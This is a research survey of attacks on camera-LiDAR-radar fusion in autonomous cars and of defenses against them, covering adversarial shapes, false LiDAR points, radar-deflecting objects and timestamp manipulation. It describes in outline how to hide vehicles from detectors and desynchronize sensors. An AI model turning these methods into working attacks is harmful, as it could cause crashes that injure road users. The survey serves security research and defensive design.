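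Suppose the correct answer leads by 6, LiDAR has a weight of 3 and a sensitivity of 1, and the camera has a weight of 1 and a sensitivity of 10. The classifier is then guaranteed to withstand LiDAR changes up to size 2 but camera changes only up to size 0.6, even though it gives LiDAR three times the weight. The real limits may be higher, and the two sensors' changes are measured in different units. Still, the formula offers a plausible explanation for why AVOD, which relied on LiDAR, failed when its camera was attacked.

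Tests with random noise or missing sensors mainly measure how much a model relies on each sensor. When Cheng and colleagues randomized pixels or LiDAR points, the LiDAR noise degraded the fused models more than the pixel noise did. A more recent model, *MambaFusion* (2026), retained 85.2% of its mAP with no camera input but only 67.3% with no LiDAR. Neither test shows what an optimized camera attack would do. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021), Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues found that the image contributed more than the point cloud to the success of an attack on both sensors.

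### Cameras with radar instead of LiDAR

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published the broadest test of camera-radar fusion. They evaluated five existing models on data from nuScenes. CRN and RADIANT detect objects in 3D, and RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each point in an image.

The researchers degraded the camera images in eight ways. Three were ordinary blurs, and four were motion blurs (vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational). The eighth imitated an extra lens in front of the camera that magnifies or shrinks part of the view. For radar, they introduced errors in the measured distances, added false points or removed real ones. They changed one sensor type at a time, and the camera tests altered only the front camera's images.

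The table shows mAP for the two detectors under the strongest setting of three of the camera tests and all three radar tests.

| Test | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera tests, clean data | 0.363 | 0.473 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.272 | 0.353 |
| Vertical motion blur | 0.272 | 0.354 |
| Extra lens | 0.270 | 0.366 |
| Radar tests, clean data | 0.380 | 0.575 |
| Distance errors of 200% | 0.365 | 0.530 |
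| 70% of points removed | 0.370 | 0.559 |
| False points equal to 50% of the original number | 0.372 | 0.537 |

CRN's clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so each result can be compared only with the clean score from the same set of tests. The clean score in the radar tests matches the test-set score CRN's developers reported for their largest model, but the one in the camera tests is much lower. Zhou and colleagues may have used different versions of CRN or different parts of the dataset for the two sets. Relative to the corresponding clean scores, strong vertical blur reduced CRN's mAP by 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points reduced it by 3%.

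Depth estimation degraded more. Strong vertical blur raised Cam&mmWave's average error about fivefold, from 2.04 to 10.42, while the 200% radar distance errors raised it only to 2.31. Even the mildest vertical blur more than tripled Cam&mmWave's error. DORN's error more than quadrupled under the strong blur.

In most camera tests, the detectors' scores stopped falling at roughly 75% of their clean values, about 0.353 for CRN and 0.271 for RADIANT. Two different networks would be unlikely to share that limit by chance. The most likely explanation is that the front image had become useless and the remaining score came from the other five cameras, which were still clean. If so, radar did almost nothing to replace the front camera. The leveling off also weakens Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that moderate blur can be about as harmful as strong blur, because once the front camera's contribution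 was gone, more blur could not lower the score much.

The researchers did not tune these "attacks" to the networks. Optimized false radar points might do far more damage than random ones, so the small radar effects are not good evidence that these systems are secure against radar attacks. CRN also had an advantage when points went missing, because its developers had randomly removed radar points during training.

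### Why radar did not take over

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' dependence on cameras. Radar returns are sparse compared with the dense information in images. Many detectors first use the image to propose where objects might be, then keep only the radar points that match those proposals. These detectors also give less weight to points that look unreliable.

This filtering removes many false radar points before they can affect the output. But if the camera fails and produces no proposal for an object, the filtering may also remove that object's radar points, which would prevent good radar data from correcting a bad image.

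CRN works somewhat differently, using radar to guide where its image features go on the bird's-eye map. If blur has ruined those features, radar helps place them correctly, but the information in them is still bad. CRN also has separate radar features, but according to *CRN* (2023), these contain much less detail about what an object is.

Zhou and colleagues did not test a camera-only detector, but CRN's developers did in an earlier experiment with switched-off sensors. They measured mAP for cars only, as follows:

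| Sensors switched off | Camera-only BEVDepth | CRN, camera and radar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.494 | 0.688 |
| One of six cameras | 0.411 | 0.624 |
| Three of six cameras | 0.242 | 0.489 |
| All six cameras | 0 | 0.128 |
| All radars | Not applicable | 0.438 |

With half of its cameras off, CRN nearly matched BEVDepth with all six working, so radar clearly helped. But a network trained on two sensors can depend on having both. With every camera off, CRN scored 0.128, while CenterPoint, a detector trained only on radar, scored 0.306, so the radar data contained enough information for CRN to do better. CRN without radar also did worse than BEVDepth, which had never used radar.

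This experiment also differs from Zhou and colleagues' in ways that favor CRN. Radar is better suited to finding cars than to finding some of the other classes in the full nuScenes score, and the fused detectors were trained for the test with extra data augmentation. A switched-off camera may also be less harmful than one that supplies misleading features.

Fused detectors can be designed to depend less on the camera. *Boosting Instance Awareness via Cross-View Correlation with 4D Radar and Camera* (2026) introduces SIFormer, a detector for newer radars that also measure height. SIFormer still performed well with radar alone, while SGDet3D, an earlier fused model, did poorly. *SARFusion*, a camera-LiDAR system, estimates each sensor's reliability across the whole scene and combines this with evidence about individual objects. It uses both because weather may degrade a whole image, while distance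 or a blocked view affects only some objects.

Zhou and colleagues propose a similar approach for radar, but they haven't tested it. One part compares the distances that the camera and radar estimate for the same point:

$$e=\frac{|d_c-d_r|}{\sigma_c+\sigma_r+\epsilon}.$$

Here $d_c$ and $d_r$ are the two distances, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ are their estimated uncertainties, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the camera estimates 30 meters and the radar 40. With uncertainties of 4 meters and 1 meter, the disagreement score is about 2. If blur raises the camera's uncertainty to 9 meters, the score falls to about 1, though the distances haven't changed. The system should then rely less on the camera, but this works only if the network reports the higher uncertainty, and an attacked network can report low uncertainty for a wrong distance. The score also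 doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing both readings with a prediction based on earlier frames.

### More robust than a camera is not the same as robust

The studies that seem to disagree about fusion used very different tests:

| Study | Task and model | Change to the camera image | Camera-only comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2D detection; models trained from random weights | Small optimized edits | Yes, with the same basic design |
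| Park and colleagues | 3D detection; AVOD trained on KITTI | Optimized edits and patches | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | 3D detection; published models | Optimized patches | Yes, with a different design |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3D detection and depth estimation; published models | Blur and lens distortion, not optimized | No |

Only Wang and colleagues compared closely matched models with and without LiDAR. In their tests, adding LiDAR usually made the detector perform better under attack, but this doesn't show that the fused detector was safe. Results from Park and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues suggest that attacking or corrupting the camera can seriously impair a fused system. Neither group included a camera-only comparison, so their results can't show whether fusion helped. A fused detector can perform better under attack than a camera-only one and still be seriously impaired.

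With Cheng and colleagues' object patches, the fused models kept 21% of their original detection score for the target vehicle, while the camera-only BEVFormer kept 10%. Fusion helped a little by that measure, but on average both kinds of detector missed the vehicle. With the researchers' road patch, mAP was 0.353 for BEVFusion-PKU, 0.514 for BEVFormer and 0.553 for BEVFusion-MIT. A fused detector can therefore perform worse under attack than a camera-only alternative. BEVFormer used a different image network, so the comparison doesn't establish that adding LiDAR made BEVFusion-PKU weaker.

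A fused detector may also do better against small changes but show no advantage when an attack is strong enough to defeat every model. This may have happened in the tests by Yang, Lin and colleagues.

Whether the task is 2D or 3D detection probably matters as well. A 2D detector can draw a box from the image alone, so LiDAR provides more evidence that an object is there. A 3D detector also has to locate the object in space, so it depends more on LiDAR or radar for distance, but it may still use image features to decide whether to report the object. This could explain why AVOD's detections matched the LiDAR data when the two sensors showed different scenes, yet it still missed cars when only the image changed.

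The role of starting weights is less clear, because none of these studies isolated their effect. A direct test would be to train fused and camera-only versions of a 3D detector with the same image network and the same starting weights, then optimize a separate camera attack against each. The test would also need to limit how many nearby pedestrians and vehicles the detector may miss, since a fused model could perform better overall under attack and still miss the car ahead.

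## Attacks that make several sensors report the same falsehood

The attacks in the previous section left the LiDAR or radar data accurate. The security case for fusion depends on the assumption that an attacker can't fool all the sensors at once. Cao and colleagues tested that assumption in 2021 with a single physical object. Other researchers have since used false LiDAR points, objects that also deflect radar, and coordinated false data for two sensors.

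### What a consistency check measures

In late fusion, a common consistency check projects the LiDAR network's 3D box onto the camera image and compares it with the camera network's box. In *SoK*, their 2026 survey, Khan, Islam and Hasan write the condition for a match as

$$\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{Proj}(b_L),\,b_C\big)>\tau,$$

where $b_L$ is the LiDAR box, $b_C$ is the camera box and $\tau$ is the minimum overlap. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. If a LiDAR box has no match in the image, the system can discard it or raise an alarm. As with any such tolerance, ordinary noise prevents designers from setting $\tau$ close to 1.

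The check measures whether the sensors agree, not whether they are right. If both networks miss an object, there are no boxes to compare. The boxes overlap if an attacker puts false LiDAR points where the camera already shows a real car, or creates the same nonexistent pedestrian in both sensors.

The fusion rule also determines how many sensors an attacker has to fool. If a car with three sensors reports an object whenever any one of them detects it, an attacker has to fool all three to hide a real object but only one to create a false one. If the car instead requires all three to agree, creating a false object becomes harder, but fooling one sensor is enough to hide a real one.

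### One object that two networks miss

Cao and colleagues looked for an object that both the camera network and the LiDAR network would miss. They changed its shape, because shape affects both the image and the point cloud. Starting from a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, they adjusted its surface to minimize roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[C_{\text{cam}}(t(S))+C_{\text{LiDAR}}(t(S))+\lambda R(S)\big].$$

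Here $S$ is the altered shape, and $t$ moves and rotates it at random so that the attack works from more than one position. The two $C$ terms are the networks' confidence that an object is present. The term $R$ penalizes rough surfaces, which are hard to print and look suspicious, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. A separate limit keeps the shape close to the original.

The white-box attack targeted networks from Apollo and Autoware. These systems combine the networks' finished detections, so no fusion rule can recover an object that both networks miss.

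The attack was hard to optimize against the LiDAR networks because they sort points into cells and use statistics such as the number of points in each cell. A tiny change in the surface usually doesn't change the count, so the optimizer has no direction to follow. Cao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test of whether a point is in a cell with a smooth curve that rises steeply near the cell boundary. With this change, the attack on the newest Apollo networks hid the cone in all 100 test scenes. A genetic algorithm, which doesn't need a smooth curve, succeeded in 9%, and random dents of similar size succeeded in 8%.

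The researchers made those scenes by rendering the object into KITTI recordings. The attack succeeded at least 91% of the time across three types of object and four pairs of networks. The cone's success rate averaged more than 95% at distances from 5 to 35 meters. Objects designed for one pair of networks also fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time, so an attacker might not need to know which networks a car uses.

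The physical evidence is more limited. On a real car, the researchers tested only the LiDAR. Its network missed a printed cube in 107 of 108 frames but detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. They tested a camera and a LiDAR together only on a miniature road, where the networks detected an ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions and missed the altered one at 18. At full scale, the cone would have been 3 to 3.5 meters from the sensors, at most half the 7-meter braking distance that Cao and colleagues give for 25 miles per hour, so the test can't show whether a car would detect the cone in time to stop. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one.

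Cao and colleagues tried six existing defenses. The best reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without harming normal performance. They expected that radar, or more cameras and LiDARs in other positions, would make such an object harder, but not impossible, to design. By April 2021 they had informed 31 companies about the attack, and 17 had replied and begun investigating.

The cone still reflected laser pulses, so the LiDAR data contained its points even though the network did not detect it. A simpler rule, braking for any solid cluster of points in the lane, might have stopped the car, but would probably also cause unnecessary braking.

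### False points behind a real car

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker with far less access, who knows nothing about the perception software and can't alter the camera image. The attacker adds points to the LiDAR's point cloud by sending it false laser signals.

The first simulated attack added false cars without accounting for what the camera showed. It generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three fused detectors, including AVOD. A fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. Fusion therefore protected most of the detectors from this attack.

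The researchers' second method, the frustum attack, exploits the camera's inability to measure distance directly. A point $X$ meters to the side, $Y$ meters up and $Z$ meters ahead appears in the image at

$$u=\frac{fX}{Z},\qquad v=\frac{fY}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length. If $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ all double, $u$ and $v$ stay the same. The camera's box around a car therefore corresponds to a pyramid of possible positions extending away from the camera, which is called a frustum. False LiDAR points anywhere inside it land within the box when the software projects them onto the image. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the real car is.

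In one example, the researchers added 20 false points about 7 meters behind a car 25 meters away. The car had 238 LiDAR points, but the fused detector placed the car at the false points.

They simulated more than 75 million such attacks on KITTI against three LiDAR-only and four fused detectors. For nearly every car 15 to 40 meters away, at least one combination of point count and distance produced a false detection. This result shows whether a successful attack exists, not how often a single attempt would work. At 35 meters, some version of the attack could also make about half of the real cars disappear from every detector except EPNet.

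Existing defenses performed poorly. CARLO rejects a detected object if too many laser beams seem to pass through it, but 92% to 100% of the successful frustum attacks still worked. Shadow-Catcher, which looks for an abnormal laser shadow behind an object, stopped more of the attacks, but when paired with the fused detectors it also rejected 64% to 97% of the real objects. CARLO also created a new weakness, because an attacker who added points behind a real car 50 meters away could make it discard that car more than 40% of the time.

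Hallyburton and colleagues did not run LIFE, a defense that directly compares camera and LiDAR data, but argued from its design that it would miss the attack. LIFE's developers had reported that it could fail to detect false points behind or very near real objects. Comparing camera and radar distances, as Zhou and colleagues proposed, might work better because a frustum attack changes an object's apparent distance, but the camera's distance estimate would have to be accurate enough to reveal the shift.

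### Hiding a car from three sensors

Adding radar makes it harder to hide an object, because color patterns and false laser signals don't affect radar. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, used small objects that interfered with the camera, LiDAR and radar. A color pattern misled the camera network, and the objects' positions added misleading points to the LiDAR data. Smooth metal surfaces reflected radar waves away from the receiver, which weakened the echo from the car behind them.

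Trees and lampposts also reflect radar, so the software ignores echoes below a threshold to avoid constant false alarms. The attack therefore only has to weaken the car's echo until it falls below that threshold.

Zhu and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully knew the perception software but had no access to the victim's sensor data. The attacker could choose a road in advance and design the objects using simulations or data from similar sensors.

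The researchers then tested the attack on a real Lincoln with a camera, LiDAR and radar. They drove it toward another car while two drones held the objects in place. In a separate test, they mounted the objects on the target car, disguised as advertising. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each sensor's software detected the target.

| Sensor | Before drone attack | With drones | Before mounted attack | With mounted objects |
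|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 97% | 4% | 92% | 6% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% | 100% | 1% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues counted the car as detected if any one sensor found it, the hardest rule for an attacker trying to hide something. The drone attack still succeeded in 90% of 351 frames. If the sensors had missed the car independently, all three would have missed it in 89% of frames ($0.96\times0.93\times1.00$). Three sensors protect well if each fails only occasionally, but not if an attacker can make each fail almost every time.

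A separate test on 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar gives some support to the argument for adding sensors. An earlier rooftop object, designed against only a camera and LiDAR, never hid the car, because the radar detected it every time. Zhu and colleagues' objects, however, hid the car in 94% of scenes.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much attacking each sensor changed the final detection. For BEVFusion, which merges intermediate features, LiDAR accounted for 81% of the effect and the camera for 19%. For a system that combined finished detections from three sensors, the shares were 37% for LiDAR, 35% for the camera and 28% for radar. An attacker may therefore need to fool only one sensor in the first system but several in the second. However, Cheng and colleagues' camera patches defeated BEVFusion models, so attacking a sensor with a small share can still work.

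As a defense, the researchers retrained the system to be less sensitive to objects placed at vulnerable positions around a car. The attack's success rate fell to 50%, and the system still detected every car when there was no attack.

### A phantom in both sensors

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) propose an attack meant to make a camera and a LiDAR sensor report the same nonexistent object. Infrared light makes a pedestrian or car appear in the camera image, while false LiDAR signals create a matching cluster of points. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works, but does need a clear line of sight and a good estimate of how the two sensors are aligned.

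The researchers simulated the attack by editing 400 KITTI scenes, without building any of this hardware. They inserted a picture of an object into each image and a cluster of points at the corresponding position in the LiDAR data. The detector detected the phantom object in 342 scenes (85.5%), with rates of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians. Average confidence in the successful cases was 0.75 for cars but only 0.56 for pedestrians, just above their 0.5 threshold for success.

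It is unclear how much the camera contributed. Khan and Hasan describe their system as early fusion, which attaches image features to LiDAR points before a network called PointPillars processes them. PointPillars can also run on LiDAR alone, as it did in tests by Hallyburton and colleagues. Khan and Hasan don't report results for inserting only the LiDAR points or only the picture, so the false points alone might explain most of the 85.5%.

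The experiment also used realistic phantoms, drawn from a library of real cars and pedestrians, and a good detector should recognize such data as cars and pedestrians. The result supports the point that a detector can't reject a phantom if the data from both sensors look genuine. It doesn't show that an attacker could produce such data on a road, and Khan and Hasan did not test a defense.

### Few studies attack fusion itself

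*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan) covers 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on driving perception, published from 2019 to 2025. Only seven targeted systems with several sensors, and four of those attacked more than one sensor. In a separate classification, 41 studies manipulated sensor inputs and six attacked the fusion stage. Only 15 studies included real-world tests.

Seven is probably an undercount of the wider literature, since the group omits Park and colleagues' camera attack on AVOD and Abdelfattah and colleagues' attack on both camera and LiDAR. But the imbalance is large enough that a few missing studies would not change it.

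Khan, Islam and Hasan attribute the gap partly to practical difficulties. Joint attacks require expertise in several fields, and academic researchers rarely have access to the fusion software in commercial cars. Common driving simulators also can't realistically model an infrared projection and a false LiDAR signal together. They argue that the gap also exists because researchers who find a weakness in one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it. The lack of published attacks on fusion is therefore weak evidence that fusion is secure.

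### The cost of aligning an attack

Joint attacks that use a separate device for each sensor are costly and hard to coordinate. Khan, Islam and Hasan estimate that the false camera and LiDAR signals would have to arrive within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. A car going 20 meters per second moves a meter in 50 milliseconds, so a late signal could separate the camera and LiDAR parts of the phantom. Sunlight and distance also weaken the infrared image, and filters in automotive cameras block much of what remains.

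An attacker who uses a single physical object doesn't have to synchronize anything. Most of the effort goes into learning about the perception software and designing an object to fool it before the attack. Zhu and colleagues' drones also had to hold position, but the attack still worked with placement errors larger than the drones' average drift.

The frustum attack avoids the problem differently, by using a real car as the object the camera sees. The attacker has to control only one device, which must point at the victim's LiDAR. Cost and the need for coordination therefore protect much better against a phantom created from nothing than against an attack that hides a real object or moves its apparent position.

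### Distance, motion and tracking

A driving system doesn't react to every detection. It tracks objects over many frames and ignores measurements that don't fit their expected movement. Hallyburton and colleagues tested the frustum attack against a tracker that calculates

$$g=z^{\top}Q^{-1}z,$$

where $z$ is the difference between an object's measured and predicted positions, and $Q$ describes how large that difference normally is. The tracker rejects a measurement if $g$ is too high. In one dimension, with a normal error of 1 meter, a sudden jump of 7 meters gives $g=49$, far above the usual 99% limit of about 6.6. A shift of 1 meter gives $g=1$ and passes. An attacker can therefore move an object a long way by moving it gradually.

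One simulated attack added ten false clusters over two seconds, each closer to the victim than the last. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second. Another attack added five clusters over one second, which made a car ahead seem to speed up and pull away, although its speed had not changed. A car using adaptive cruise control could respond by accelerating toward it.

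The researchers also added false points to data recorded in a driving simulator and ran Apollo on the result. Apollo detected an object that was not there and braked hard. In physical tests, a device could move a cluster of false points smoothly behind a target car, even when that car was moving, but the device and the victim's LiDAR stayed still. To attack a LiDAR on a moving car, the device would have to keep aiming at it, which the researchers had not demonstrated.

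Zhu and colleagues' tests provide better evidence about a moving victim. No sensor detected the target when it was more than 15 meters away. Detection rose to 5% of frames between 10 and 15 meters, and to 24% between 5 and 10 meters. Varying the speed from 5 to 20 miles per hour made little difference, probably because the software processed each frame separately.

The tests began 30 meters from the target, but a car traveling at highway speed has to detect a stationary vehicle from much farther away to stop in time. The tests didn't test whether the same objects would hide a vehicle at those distances.

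Tracking could make a hiding attack more effective. Apollo and Autoware require several detections within a short time before they accept an object as real, which helps them ignore false alarms. Zhu and colleagues argue that this rule would also make them ignore the few frames in which a sensor did detect the target. When they fed the attacked perception results into Apollo's planning software, the simulated car hit the target in both test scenes. Without the attack, it stopped 8 meters away.

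## Attacks on the timing between sensors

The joint attacks in the previous section had to make two or more sensors miss the same object or report the same false one. An attacker who controls the timing of the data can cause errors while leaving every measurement accurate. Delayed images are a problem for a single camera too, but fusion also requires the image and the point cloud to describe the same moment. If they don't, the fused result can be wrong even though both measurements are correct.

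### Two meters in a tenth of a second

Suppose that a car is approaching and the gap is closing at 20 meters per second. A LiDAR scan that is 0.1 seconds old shows the car

$$20\ \text{m/s}\times 0.1\ \text{s}=2\ \text{m}$$

farther away than it is now. The scan was accurate when the LiDAR took it, but a current image and this scan put the same car in two places. Poor calibration also misplaces one sensor's readings relative to another's, but an error caused by delay grows with speed and disappears when nothing moves.

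A 2-meter position error is enough to fail most detection benchmarks, which often require an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5 or 0.7. If a car is 4 meters long and the predicted box is perfect except for being 2 meters too far back, the predicted and true boxes overlap by 2 meters and together span 6, so the IoU is 0.33. To reach 0.7, the box can be off by only about 0.7 meters.

### How a false timestamp misleads the fusion stage

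Messages from different sensors reach the fusion computer at irregular intervals, so each carries a timestamp. The computer keeps a short queue of recent messages from each sensor and pairs an image with the LiDAR scan whose timestamp is closest:

$$j^*=\arg\min_k\big|t_C-t_L^{(k)}\big|,\qquad \text{accepted if }\ \big|t_C-t_L^{(j^*)}\big|\le\tau.$$

Here $t_C$ is the image's timestamp, $t_L^{(k)}$ is the timestamp of scan $k$, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. The rule compares timestamps, not the moments when the sensors took their measurements. If a scan is half a second old but has a current timestamp, the calculated difference is zero. At 20 meters per second, the position error is 10 meters.

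*On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025, since revised) describes DejaVu, an attack on this rule. The attacker needs access to the car's internal network, for example through the diagnostic port, a flaw in the entertainment system or a part tampered with during manufacturing. The attacker can then disrupt the sensors' shared clock, rewrite timestamps, or pose as a sensor and resend old data.

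The researchers tested the first method on a small automotive network that replayed KITTI recordings. A malicious device took over as the reference clock and repeatedly set the time back. The fusion computer kept accepting pairs of sensor readings as simultaneous when the true time difference was well above its 0.1-second tolerance. Even with correctly synchronized clocks, that tolerance could allow the 2-meter error in the example above.

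### Late LiDAR and late images

To measure the effect on perception, Shahriar and colleagues shifted recorded data by whole frames. They tested two 3D detectors, MVXNet on KITTI and BEVFusion on nuScenes. The table shows AP, on a scale of 0 to 100, when only the LiDAR data was late.

| Detector and class | No delay | LiDAR one frame late |
|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 |
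| MVXNet, cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion, motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 |

One frame lasts about 0.1 seconds in KITTI but may last longer in the nuScenes test, because nuScenes has labels only twice a second. Late images had almost no effect on MVXNet but lowered BEVFusion's AP for cars by 7.4%. Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues had already found a similar imbalance in *Sync or Sink?* (2024), without considering an attacker.

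Tracking showed the opposite pattern. MMF-JDT uses a camera and LiDAR to follow cars from frame to frame. Delaying its images by three frames reduced its tracking accuracy by 73%. This score falls with each missed car, false alarm or mixed-up identity. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the tracker relies more on image detail, which it uses to recognize the same car again, than on exact 3D boxes.

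The detection results don't show that disagreement between the sensors caused most of the loss in accuracy. When both of BEVFusion's sensors were one frame late, the images and scans still matched each other, but its AP for cars fell to 9.6, probably because the benchmark compared old positions with current labels. That mismatch would also lower a LiDAR-only detector's score. With only the LiDAR late, AP was 30.5, so the current images helped.

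The tracker lost only 1.4% of its accuracy when both sensors were five frames late, which suggests that its score did not penalize old positions in the same way. A car using that tracker would still be reacting to where traffic had been half a second earlier. The tracker lost 60.5% of its accuracy when random delays put the two sensors out of step with each other.

### When a late camera is worse than no camera

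*Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), from the robotaxi company Zoox, gives better evidence that fusion itself creates a weakness. The researchers tested a detector that uses cameras, LiDAR and radar. During training, they sometimes removed one sensor's features so that the detector would learn to work without them. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

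| Camera input | Cyclists | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 32.1% | 52.8% | 28.2% |
| 0.1 seconds late | 14.1% | 36.6% | 6.3% |
| Removed | 30.9% | 52.9% | 30.1% |
| 0.1 seconds late, after training on late data | 32.1% | 52.1% | 26.8% |

A slight delay in the camera images cut the pedestrian score by more than three quarters, while removing the camera entirely hardly changed the scores. The LiDAR and radar data contained enough information for the detector to do much better, but it combined that data with images that no longer matched. Training the detector on a dataset that included only about 1% late data restored most of the performance.

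*Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared four camera-LiDAR detectors on KITTI scenes. The table shows the detectors' recall in city traffic when one sensor's data is 0.2 seconds late.

| Detector | Fusion method | No delay | Camera late | LiDAR late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | Late | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Frustum ConvNet | In stages | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
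| EPNet | Mid-level | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| VirConv-L | Early | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

CLOCs combines finished detections from the camera and LiDAR, and Frustum ConvNet uses detections in the image to choose which LiDAR points to examine. In both designs, a late image can therefore cause detection errors even when the LiDAR scan is current. On a highway, the same camera delay reduced both detectors' recall to zero. The test car and the oncoming cars were each traveling at about 100 kilometers per hour, so the gap between them closed by about 11 meters during the delay.

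Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that early fusion is more resilient because the network can use all the raw data. The evidence is weak because they tested only one detector of each type, and VirConv-L's results look too good. In a scene where the test car drove past parked cars at about 30 kilometers per hour, VirConv-L still found 85% of them with LiDAR data 1.6 seconds old. The test car would have moved about 13 meters in that time, so the old scan could not have supplied the correct positions. VirConv-L turns images into 3D points, normally using LiDAR measurements. If the researchers generated those points before applying the delay, the detector still had current distance information.

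### Collisions in a driving simulator

Shahriar and colleagues also attacked Autoware in a simulated Tokyo district. The attacker posed as the car's three LiDARs and sent earlier scans with new timestamps. In one scenario, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck at an intersection and hit it head-on. In another, it made an emergency stop for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also distorted the car's estimate of its own position, and the car drove into a curb. The researchers don't report how often the attack succeeded and have not tested it on a real car.

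These crashes show that old LiDAR data is dangerous, but they provide little evidence about camera-LiDAR fusion because the simulated car's only camera was for traffic lights and Autoware detected other vehicles mainly with LiDAR. The attacker also had enough access to send invented point clouds. However, replaying real scans is easier, and a defense that checks each scan for unnatural data would not detect the replay.

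### Checking whether the sensors saw the same moment

If the attacker controls the timestamps, a defense has to look at the data itself. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network called AION to convert images and LiDAR scans into lists of numbers that are similar when both come from the same moment. AION compares every recent image with every recent scan and arranges the similarity scores in a grid:

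$$S_{ij}=\frac{r_C^{(i)}\cdot r_L^{(j)}}{\|r_C^{(i)}\|\,\|r_L^{(j)}\|}.$$

Here $r_C^{(i)}$ represents image $i$ and $r_L^{(j)}$ represents scan $j$. When the sensors are synchronized, the highest similarity scores lie on the diagonal, where $i=j$. If the images are one frame late, the best matches move off the diagonal. The dynamic time warping algorithm finds the path through the grid with the highest total similarity, and AION raises an alarm when that path or its total departs too far from normal.

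Across seven kinds of timing attack on KITTI and nuScenes, the detector AION averaged an AUROC of about 0.95 when only one sensor was affected. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked sequence a higher alarm score than a clean one, and guessing gives 0.5.

A detector used in a car must also raise few false alarms. With its threshold set to flag fewer than 1% of clean sequences, AION caught between 3% and 71% of the attacked sequences in the single-sensor tests, depending on the attack and dataset. Some sequences in an attack are only slightly misaligned, and the detector has several chances to catch a long attack. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, a car that checks ten times a second could still have a false alarm about every ten seconds, so it could not brake hard at each one.

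An attacker could evade AION by delaying both sensors equally. When both sensors froze on the same moment, AUROC fell to 0.13 on KITTI and 0.10 on nuScenes, so AION usually scored the attacked data as better aligned than normal data. When the attacker reversed the frame order in both sensors, AION did no better than chance.

The revised DejaVu study tests a simpler detector that learns what normal similarity grids look like. Against constant attacks on both sensors, it scored 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes. This doesn't necessarily contradict AION's result, because the test is based on the study's clock attack, after which the two sensors recover at different rates and fall out of step. The detector scored lower against random attacks, 0.92 and 0.88, because they sometimes left the sensors aligned and looked more like ordinary timing errors.

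Any test that only compares the sensors with each other has the same blind spot. Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, consider a system that combines two images with one LiDAR scan taken halfway between them. They measure its misalignment as

$$M=t_L-\tfrac12t_{C1}-\tfrac12t_{C2}.$$

If the images are from 0 and 100 milliseconds and the scan is from 50, $M$ is zero. It is still zero if all three are half a second older, so detecting that delay requires an outside reference, such as a trusted clock. Shahriar and colleagues suggest motion sensors and other vehicle data, but an attacker who can also delay those messages might defeat that check.

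### Clock drift and dropped frames

Sensors also lose synchronization without an attacker, because clocks drift, networks slow down and computers drop frames. In a 30-minute recording from a busy area, Fan and colleagues found that the camera or LiDAR data was sometimes one frame late. Several of the attacks used to test AION imitate such faults, so one could not tell from an alarm whether someone had caused the delay.

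When the clocks are accurate, the system can tell how old late data is and correct for it. *AsyncBEV* (2026) describes a method that shifts one sensor's features to compensate for a known delay. A detector with this correction performed better with data 500 milliseconds out of step than the original detector did at 50 milliseconds. Fan and colleagues' detector also receives the time difference between the camera and each LiDAR or radar point. A forged timestamp could make that difference appear to be zero, so neither detector's results show that it would withstand DejaVu.

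An attacker can also choose when to cause the delay and how long it lasts. A dropped frame on an empty road does little harm, but an attacker can wait until a truck is approaching an intersection. Tests with random timing faults may therefore understate the danger.

### How much access the attacker needs

DejaVu assumes the attacker has access to the car's network, which neither a patch on a road nor Khan and Hasan's phantom attack requires. Such an attacker doesn't have to aim or synchronize false signals, but first has to break into the car and learn how its sensors communicate. With that much control, the attacker may be able to alter the sensor data directly, which could do more damage than delaying it.

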